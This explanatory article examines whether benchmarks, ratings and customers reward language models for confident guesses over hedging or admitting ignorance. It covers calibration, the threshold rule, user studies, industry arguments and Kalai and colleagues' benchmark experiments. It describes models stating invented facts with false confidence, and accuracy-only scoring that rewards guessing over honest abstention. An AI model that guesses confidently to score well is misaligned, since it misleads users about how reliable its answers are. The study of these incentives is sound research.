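# Whether AI users and markets reward confident answers over expressed uncertainty

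## Confidence, hedging and abstention, and when a guess is worth giving

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, including many they have no good basis for answering. A developer can train a model to guess in those cases, to guess with a warning, or to admit that it does not know. The choice depends partly on principle and partly on what brings high test scores, good user ratings, and sales. Researchers disagree about how much those incentives favor confident guesses.

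In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew them. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Each reply was a confident guess that gave a specific date with no sign of doubt. The model could instead have hedged, by giving an answer in words that signal doubt ("I think it's 15 June, but I'm not sure"), or abstained, by declining to answer because of doubt ("I don't know"). The wrong dates were hallucinations, the field's term for plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. More than one model does this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues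 (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion.

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes hedging from abstaining by whether the model has a leading guess. If it has none, it should use words like "I don't know". If it has a guess with a decent likelihood of being wrong, it should use "I think" or "It might be". By default, OpenAI wants the model to express this uncertainty in conversational language, without percentages.

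### Calibration, and the gap between a model's odds and its words

Stated confidence is the certainty an answer expresses through words, tone or a number. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches "70% sure" to each. If 70 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Kalai and colleagues recount how the statistician A. P. Dawid described the strict version using a weather forecaster. For every probability the forecaster uses, it should rain on about that share of the days with that forecast.

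A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. To abstain on the questions it would get wrong, a model also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a level of discrimination typical of published results. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. With the best discrimination they found in the literature on factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. They call this loss a "utility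 tax" and observe that model providers are often unwilling to accept it.

The word "confidence" also refers to two things that can differ. Internal confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer. Researchers often estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Three different birthdays in three attempts suggest a low internal probability for each. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, and those replies expressed no doubt.

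*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's internal confidence with the confidence it expresses. It measures the first by how rarely repeated samples contradict a claim, and the second by using psycholinguistic studies to translate hedging phrases into ranges of probability. *MetaFaith* (2025) makes the comparison claim by claim, since one sentence can mix firm and doubtful parts. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", only the year is hedged. The score is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive each claim sounds and how confident the model is internally, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the occupation scores 1.0 on both, and the year scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for internal confidence, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and the sentence scores 0.8.

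This match between wording and internal confidence is called faithful calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary calibration because it does not depend on accuracy. A model that firmly gives the same false date every time is faithfully calibrated, even though it is wrong. The distinction matters for any study of users, who see only the words and usually cannot learn the probabilities behind them.

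### The threshold rule

Whether a doubtful answer is worth giving depends on how much a wrong one costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Write p for the chance that the answer is right. Answering then earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better bet when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

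p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table gives t for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if it loses 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure. An examiner can create the same incentives without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a student does best to answer only when more than 75% sure.

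No single value of L fits every question. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym, which does little harm, with an invented figure for the load an elevator can carry. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is consistent with the rule but doesn't set a threshold, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues (three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI) call the ranking vague for this reason.

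The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model of the problem. Later papers usually state the rule in terms of costs, where an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a right answer costs nothing. The system should answer only when its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out for any number of possible answers. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the probability must be above 80%.

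This is the same rule on a different scale. In the point system above, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less. The loss from abstaining relative to the loss from an error is therefore c = 1/(1 + L), so 1 − c = L/(1 + L).

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. For example, suppose L is 3 and a poorly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each answer in a batch, but only 60% are right. Since 90% is above the threshold of 75%, the model answers and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. Abstaining on the whole batch would have been better.

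### When a hedge beats both

Under Chow's rule, a system either answers or abstains. A hedged answer can be better than either if the user can check it and does so because of the warning.

Suppose checking an answer takes effort equivalent to k points and always settles whether the answer is right. A hedged answer is then worth p − k on average, because the user always checks it, gains 1 point if it is right and discards it otherwise. With L = 3, p = 0.6 and k = 0.1, an unqualified answer is worth −0.6, an abstention 0 and a hedged answer 0.5. More generally, the hedged answer is best when k is smaller than both p, the expected gain from having the candidate answer, and L(1 − p), the expected harm that checking prevents. A doubtful birthday fits these conditions well, since a candidate date is often quicker to confirm than to find.

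Yona and colleagues defend hedging on similar grounds. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a set of answers, abstaining withholds the 60% that are right. Hedging still provides those answers and makes the wrong ones less harmful. They add that the hedges have to match the model's confidence in each answer, because if a model hedges everything, users can't tell which answers are more reliable.

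The argument depends on how users respond to warnings. Some people disregard low-confidence warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think withholding the answer may be better for them. A hedged guess is worth no more than a bare guess to a user who ignores the hedge. In the example above, hedging beats abstaining only if more than about 55% of users heed the warning. The rule of thumb in OpenAI's Model Spec is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The word "should" extends the rule to users who ignore warnings, even though the warning won't change what they do.

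### What serves the user and what earns a reward

The threshold rule describes what would serve a user, given the cost of an error. A developer who follows it may or may not gain by doing so. Reward can come from three places:

- Tests reward a model through the published scores that developers optimize for and buyers compare, and under accuracy-only scoring, where L is 0, a guess never scores worse than an abstention.
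- Ratings reward it during training, when developers adjust the model toward the kinds of answers that people preferred.
- Customers reward it by coming back, subscribing or signing a contract.

Claims about what users reward are hard to assess partly because studies measure different things under similar names. Trust is how reliable a user judges an answer to be, and reliance is whether the user acts on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that human-factors researchers have long distinguished the two, and that chat logs record what users say next but mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures and points out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students in that position. One called AI "terrible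 at math", yet students still turned to it when they were stuck at two in the morning with nobody else to ask.

Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A hedge that makes users more cautious about all advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a study that reports only a fall in reliance doesn't show whether the hedge helped.

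Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that participants in a 599-person experiment were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals to answer, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for access to a system, and researchers can measure it with real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. The experimenters then drew a price at random, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than they thought the tool was worth. A bid of $0.25 implies, roughly, that the bidder thinks success with the tool is at least as likely as failure.

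*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of what users prefer. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of Meta's Llama model, then rated and ranked them and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. Ratings and stated willingness to pay favored the same model 72.3% of the time. Agreement between stated preferences and behavior, such as which model people spoke to first, was only about 30–39%. The bids were hypothetical, and the behavior measured attention rather than reliance, so the study doesn't show what people would buy or act on.

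Kirk and colleagues also scored the models on how much they committed to clear positions instead of hedging. This trait had no detectable effect on ratings out of 100, but it slightly raised a model's odds of being ranked first. Both measures came from the same people judging the same conversations, so the verdict on hedging depended on how the researchers asked. The conversations covered values, controversies and emotional wellbeing, where hedging often means declining to take sides, so the result applies only loosely to factual questions.

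## Two opposed views of what customers reward

People who build, sell and study AI models disagree about what customers reward. Some think customers want an answer to every question and will leave a product that often responds "I don't know." Others think customers who suffer the consequences of a model's mistakes prefer one that flags uncertain answers.

The chief executives of Salesforce, a business-software company, and OpenAI expressed both views at Salesforce's annual conference, Dreamforce, in 2023. According to ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023*, Salesforce's Marc Benioff said of hallucinations, "I call them lies". Hours later, in an interview with Benioff that Salesforce published, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that much of the systems' value is closely tied to their tendency to hallucinate. He said a developer could make a model say only what it is 100% sure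 of, but "it won't have the magic that people like so much".

Altman was defending creativity against an extreme rule: that a model should answer only when it is 100% sure. Under that rule, it must withhold even an answer with a 99% chance of being right. His remark does not address how customers would respond to a model that answers most questions plainly and hedges the rest.

### The case that customers want confident answers

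Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, made a detailed case for the first view in September 2025, in an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Xing was responding to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-only tests reward guessing. OpenAI's post about the paper called changing the scoring a "straightforward fix". Xing replied that the fix would be bad for business. Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, sets out the argument:

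1. Suppose ChatGPT admitted that it didn't know the answer to 30% of queries.
2. Its users are accustomed to confident answers to almost anything, and "would likely abandon such systems rapidly".
3. Estimating uncertainty also takes much more computation, because the system has to consider several possible responses and judge its confidence in them. Over millions of queries a day, that would greatly raise operating costs.
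4. The expense is worthwhile for systems that run critical business operations or economic infrastructure, where hallucinations cost far more than the extra computation.
5. Consumer products still dominate developers' priorities, however, so hallucinations will persist until the incentives change.

The 30% in the first step is a supposition, and it doesn't follow from the paper. The nearest figure there is 20%, from a hypothetical in which 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once. Kalai and colleagues reason that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This lower limit on errors applies to facts that a model can't guess from patterns. The paper doesn't estimate what share of queries ChatGPT would decline. To get that share from the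 limit, Xing would need to know how many queries ask for such facts, how often the finished product can find them, and how sure it has to be before answering.

Even so, 30% is plausible for hard factual questions. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the model's errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 39 correct answers per 100 questions (52% of 75), plus some wrong ones. But many requests to a chatbot, such as help with a letter, have no single right answer, so the share across all queries could be much lower.

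The second step is a forecast. Tangermann's account gives no data on chatbot users to support it, although the words "Expert Finds" in the headline make it sound like a research result. The forecast does have a plausible mechanism. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know* quotes a report in the journal *Science* suggesting that users who saw "I don't know" too often would look for answers elsewhere. It also quotes Xing as saying, "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." If that is right, a company that made its chatbot more cautious when others didn't would lose users to those rivals, even if the users ended up worse informed.

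The evidence partly supports the computing step. Estimating confidence by sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as giving one. But developers can also train a model to express doubt in its first and only answer, as Eikema and colleagues set out to do, which moves much of the computation into training. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues say that being calibrated takes "much less computation" than being accurate. Their example is a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori. This argument is about how capable a model must be, so it doesn't directly answer Xing's point about the computation each query requires, but it does suggest that admitting ignorance need not take much computation.

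The exception for high-stakes systems is reasonable and follows from the threshold rule, because more serious errors justify spending more to avoid them. The claim that consumer products dominate is harder to apply to the whole industry, since some developers, including Anthropic, focus on business customers.

Tim Sanders makes a related argument about sellers' incentives. Sanders is a vice president at G2, a marketplace for business software, and an executive fellow at Harvard Business School. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (June 2025), he says that chatbots could show how confident the model is in each response, but that there is no real incentive to do so: "That's the dirty little secret. Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

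Sanders's claim is weaker than Xing's. Sanders says that expressing doubt brings the seller too little to justify the cost, not that users would leave if a chatbot did it. Sanders nonetheless thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do, and advises them to "trust, but verify", which leaves the checking to the user.

Axios describes two further pressures on developers. They compete on speed, and they must make ever larger promises to raise money for the next model. Raising that money is harder if they dwell on the model's unreliability. Both pressures could discourage a company from showing doubt, even if its customers would welcome it.

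Yona and colleagues favor expressing uncertainty, but they expect product teams to object that constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, especially in fast-moving work such as coding. On this account, models trained on human ratings sound so sure partly because users prefer decisive answers.

### The case that customers reward a model that admits doubt

Anthropic has long presented reliability as a reason to buy its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2023) that many of its early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports a similar pitch two years later, quoting Amodei as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kate Jensen, who runs the company's operations in the Americas, says in the article that many customers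 choose Claude because they trust it to work, which she says includes rarely hallucinating.

Amodei also argues that the type of customer changes what a developer has reason to build. A company that sells consumers' attention to advertisers has an incentive to make its product addictive. Amodei thinks selling to businesses aligns Anthropic's incentives on safety more closely with those of its customers.

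Some professional buyers say similar things. At Dreamforce, Benioff and others named a lack of safeguards as a major obstacle to adoption, according to ITPro. Nick Johnston, who leads Salesforce's strategic technology partnerships, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic.

Johnston's explanation, however, was that those customers thought Claude was more secure than its competitors, and no buyer in Kahn's article asks for a model that says "I don't know". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", but she was also talking about safety in general. A model can be secure, and even be right more often than its rivals, without ever telling a user that it is unsure.

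Yona and colleagues add a necessary step to the argument for doubt. Every model still makes errors, so customers also need to know which answers to be wary of. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust not because the doctor knows everything but because the doctor distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks OpenAI's models still don't admit uncertainty often enough. "It's not frequent enough that GPT says 'I don't know'," he told *Nature*, in a comment reprinted in UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025).

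The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that such a model would sell better, which neither Steyvers nor Yona and colleagues do. It argues that current failure rates keep AI out of serious work, so whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up when it lacks the answer will find an enormous market.

There are several reasons to expect customers with something at stake to behave this way, the first being repeat use. Someone who asks a single question may never find out that a confident answer was wrong, but a firm that asks thousands of similar questions and keeps records can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If 20 of 100 answers marked as certain turn out to be wrong, the firm will stop believing the label and may look for another supplier.

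Checking also costs money. Suppose a model drafts a report with 40 factual claims, and each takes an employee five minutes to verify. If every claim sounds equally certain, a careful employer has to pay for 200 minutes of checking. If the model flags six doubtful claims and the other 34 are dependable, 30 minutes is enough. Yona and colleagues similarly suggest marking a particular date or line of code as uncertain rather than hedging a whole response. They add that users find a model's output harder to verify as it becomes more sophisticated, so the saving should grow as models improve.

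The saving disappears if the flags are unreliable. In *What if AI Knew When to Say “I Don’t Know”?*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Seifried (2026) observes that models already produce phrases such as "I'm not sure" all the time, often without good reason. A model will also give a confidence level when asked, but Seifried considers this a performance because the model doesn't track how well founded its claims are. A buyer who had tried such a model could reasonably conclude that its expressions of doubt were worthless and prefer a model that left them out.

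Liability gives some businesses another reason to value caution. Fortune (2024) describes an order requiring Air Canada to compensate a customer over its chatbot, though it also quotes a denial that the chatbot used AI. Either way, a company that has to pay for what its chatbot tells people has a reason to prefer one that refers doubtful questions to staff.

Errors can also damage a customer's reputation. Axios mentions a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement that recommended invented books by real authors. It also cites legal expert Damien Charlotin's database, which recorded more than 30 legal decisions in May 2025 involving lawyers who had submitted hallucinated material. Much of the embarrassment fell on the people and institutions that used the output. They had a strong reason to want a warning, though Axios takes these incidents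 as evidence that users ignore the warnings they already get.

### Where the two views agree

Both sides accept that caution is worth paying for in high-stakes professional work. Xing makes an exception for such work, and it is the market Anthropic describes. In a talk published as Stanford's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI*, Daniela Amodei said that how helpful and honest a model needs to be depends on its application. Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of Vercel, whose AI Gateway routes customers' traffic to different models, told IT Brief UK that teams use cheaper models for high-volume work and keep the most capable ones for tasks where accuracy and reliability matter.

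They also largely agree about creative work, where invention is often the goal. Yona and colleagues exclude it from their proposal, and Altman wanted models to be creative or factual depending on what the user needs.

The dispute is mainly about ordinary factual questions, particularly from consumers. Some of these questions carry high stakes. A person asking a free chatbot about a drug dose may have more to lose than a company asking for a sales summary, but Xing's exception covers only business and infrastructure systems. Each view could be right about different customers, in which case a developer might do best to sell a cautious model to hospitals and a confident one to the public.

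### The questions that divide them

Four factual questions separate the two views:

- **Do users dislike expressed doubt?** Xing's forecast concerns abstention, and the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, gives it some support. Yona and colleagues propose something different, a hedge attached to the doubtful part of an answer. Users might resent the first and accept the second. They might also say they dislike doubt and keep using the product.

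- **Do customers notice errors?** If they don't, a confident wrong answer pleases them as much as a right one, and a more honest model gains nothing from being honest. Professional buyers may have trouble here too. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools, and they complained that the products' marketing all sounded alike. The survey was about choosing tools rather than spotting wrong answers, but a buyer who can't test a product will struggle to reward the more reliable one.

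- **Who pays for errors?** Customers have the strongest reason to choose a cautious model when they bear the cost of its mistakes themselves. Often someone else does. An employee may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer while the employer pays for the consequences. The developer loses money only if customers leave, sue or demand better terms.

- **Must a well-calibrated model be less useful?** Xing assumes that it would leave many questions unanswered and cost more to run. OpenAI's post offers a more encouraging comparison from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52% of them and the older o4-mini on 1%, yet they got 22% and 24% right. The more cautious model gave up little accuracy, and its error rate was 26% instead of 75%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Yona and colleagues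 expect a heavier loss wherever a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is why they favor hedging.

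## The argument that accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Xing and Anthropic both look to customers to explain developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues look instead at the standard tests developers use to compare models before customers see them. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses on uncertain questions therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". If much of the pressure to guess comes from scoring, the people who design and report tests can reduce it, whatever users prefer.

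The team first made this argument in a September 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the current version, which includes an experiment on four frontier models, in April 2026. In that version, the team argues that pretraining produces false statements and that accuracy-only testing then discourages developers from removing them.

### Why pretraining produces false facts

Pretraining produces a base model. In the paper's birthday example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

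That limit rests on Alan Turing's method of using the items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. If 20 of the 100 birds someone has spotted in a forest belong to species they have seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that similar text would mention are missing from the data. A base model imitates text that states birthdays, so it also supplies dates for people whose birthdays are missing. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

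In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorizes every birthday in its training data and still makes errors at close to the predicted rate. All of its errors are about people whose birthdays it never saw, so a model's errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appear once in the data.

The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

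Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, m at 364, N at one billion and δ at zero, the lower limit is about 19%. With N at only 10,000, the third term alone is about 90%, so the formula gives no useful limit.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's output and its training text. Kalai and colleagues call it a measure of calibration, although it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ because most of its training text gives answers. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, which is why the limit applies to base models. Later training can move a model away from its training text, and Kalai and colleagues think it should.

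The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although real publications tend to appear in many places online. The paper suggests that these errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why a guess never loses under accuracy-only scoring

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the missing birthdays. The second half of the argument is that accuracy-only tests give the model no credit for that answer.

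Suppose a question has n plausible answers and the model is uncertain which one the grader will accept. Let p₁ be the chance that the first is right, p₂ the chance that the second is, and so on.

1. The expected score for giving answer i is 1 × pᵢ + 0 × (1 − pᵢ), which equals pᵢ.
2. A probability can't be negative, so no guess has a lower expected score than abstaining, which earns 0.
3. At least one answer on the list is right, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and the largest of them must be at least 1/n.
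4. The best guess therefore has an expected score of at least 1/n, which is more than 0, and abstaining is strictly worse.

This is the threshold rule with an error penalty of zero. The proof holds however the model was trained and however little it knows, but it assumes that an answer other than abstaining is correct. Some tests include questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that abstains on those earns the point.

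The preprint by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the consequence with two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. If, for example, both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly, B scores 64 and A scores 60, even though B gave 36 wrong answers and A gave none.

The advantage of guessing depends on how likely the guesses are to be right. A model picking birthdays at random gains about one point for every 365 questions, which would hardly show in a published score. The incentive is much stronger when a model knows enough to narrow the possibilities to two or three.

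### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own. After removing overlaps, the team had ten tests:

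| Type of task | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly multiple-choice or short-answer questions | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Mathematics problems | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Following detailed instructions | IFEval | None in practice |
| Fixing software | SWE-bench | None |
| Responding to real users' chats | WildBench | Minimal |

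WildBench, the one partial exception, has an AI grader score each response out of 10. The grader's instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than an answer with hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports models' calibration, but its main ranking uses accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues don't consider the calibration figure a substitute for an error penalty, because a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated by giving each answer 0% confidence. But a wrong answer labeled "0% sure" is hardly a confident falsehood. The objection matters most for users who ignore such labels, a group their paper mentions.

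The survey covers a small sample, which Kalai and colleagues picked for its influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". The team replies that developers and buyers focus on a few headline rankings, so a good hallucination test elsewhere has little effect. It cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which found in 2025 that AI researchers had not widely adopted hallucination benchmarks.

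### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported in OpenAI's post provide a real counterpart to Models A and B. The *Nature* article, which calls gpt-5-thinking-mini GPT-5-mini, adds two more runs on the test's 4,326 questions. In one, the models received only the questions, and in the other, they were also told always to answer.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
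|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI's post | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| *Nature*, question alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, question alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature*, told to answer | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| *Nature*, told to answer | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In both runs where the models could choose whether to answer, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. In the second run, o4-mini gets 4.6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones, so GPT-5-mini comes out ahead if the scoring deducts more than about a twelfth of a point for each error.

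The third run helps separate the effects of guessing and knowledge. When both models have to answer, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score in the second run came from guessing less often rather than from having less knowledge.

Most of those guesses were wrong. When told to answer, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 but got only 5.8 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. The model had been abstaining largely on questions it would have got wrong, and abstaining lowered its score under accuracy-only scoring.

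### The open-rubric experiment

Penalizing errors is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. They call such a question an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, which leaves the scoring unstated. With an open rubric, a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do. They recommend adding rubrics to the tests that already dominate the rankings rather than creating more hallucination tests.

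Their experiment asks whether each kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 the team ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The technique, which the paper calls a mitigation, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model looks at both answers and judges whether they agree.
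3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

With closed rubrics, the models saw only the question, and the team scored the same answers under penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. With open rubrics, the prompt also stated the scoring. The team described each penalty to the models as the equivalent partial credit for abstaining (0%, 50%, 75% or 90%), then converted the results back to a scale on which abstaining earns 0. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each response was right, wrong or not an answer.

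The table gives average scores per question for the two lower penalties, first without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
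| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

GPT-5's closed-rubric scores imply that the mitigation reduced wrong answers by 30 and right answers by 7 per 100 questions. Without a penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5's score is the share it got right, 49%. A penalty of 1 subtracts the share it got wrong and leaves 5%, so GPT-5 must have been wrong on 44% of the questions and given no answer to the remaining 7%. The same arithmetic for the mitigated version gives 42% right, 14% wrong and 44% unanswered.

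Most people looking up facts would welcome that trade, but accuracy reflects only the 7 lost answers, so GPT-5's score falls from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer judged on accuracy would reject the mitigation. With a penalty of L points per error, the mitigation changes the total for 100 questions by 30L − 7, so it raises the score when L exceeds about 0.23. At a penalty of 1, the total rises by 23 points, which matches the rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

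With open rubrics, the mitigation raises GPT-5's score from 0.50 to 0.51 without a penalty and from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1. It also raises the other three models' scores in both cases, and all four models' scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A developer would then have no reason to reject it on any of these scores.

When an open rubric has no penalty for errors, abstaining is pointless, so the team had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points comes from that choice and isn't evidence about abstention. Kalai and colleagues can fairly respond that adapting to the penalty is the purpose of an open rubric, since a system can't adapt to a rule it hasn't seen. Still, the closed-rubric scores at a penalty of 1 show that penalizing errors is enough to make caution improve a model's score, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. The open rubric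 also lets a cautious model compete on plain accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, left about a third of the questions unanswered by default and got 37% right, 12 points behind Grok 4. When the prompt told both models to guess, the gap shrank to 3 points, so most of Claude's apparent disadvantage in knowledge came from leaving questions unanswered. The team warns against reading the experiment as a controlled ranking, since it used each model's default settings. It is also somewhat unclear which OpenAI model the team tested, because the article specifies GPT-5 while *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the team's code, lists GPT-5.2.

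At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so each would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when more than 75% sure. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

### How strongly developers follow the scores

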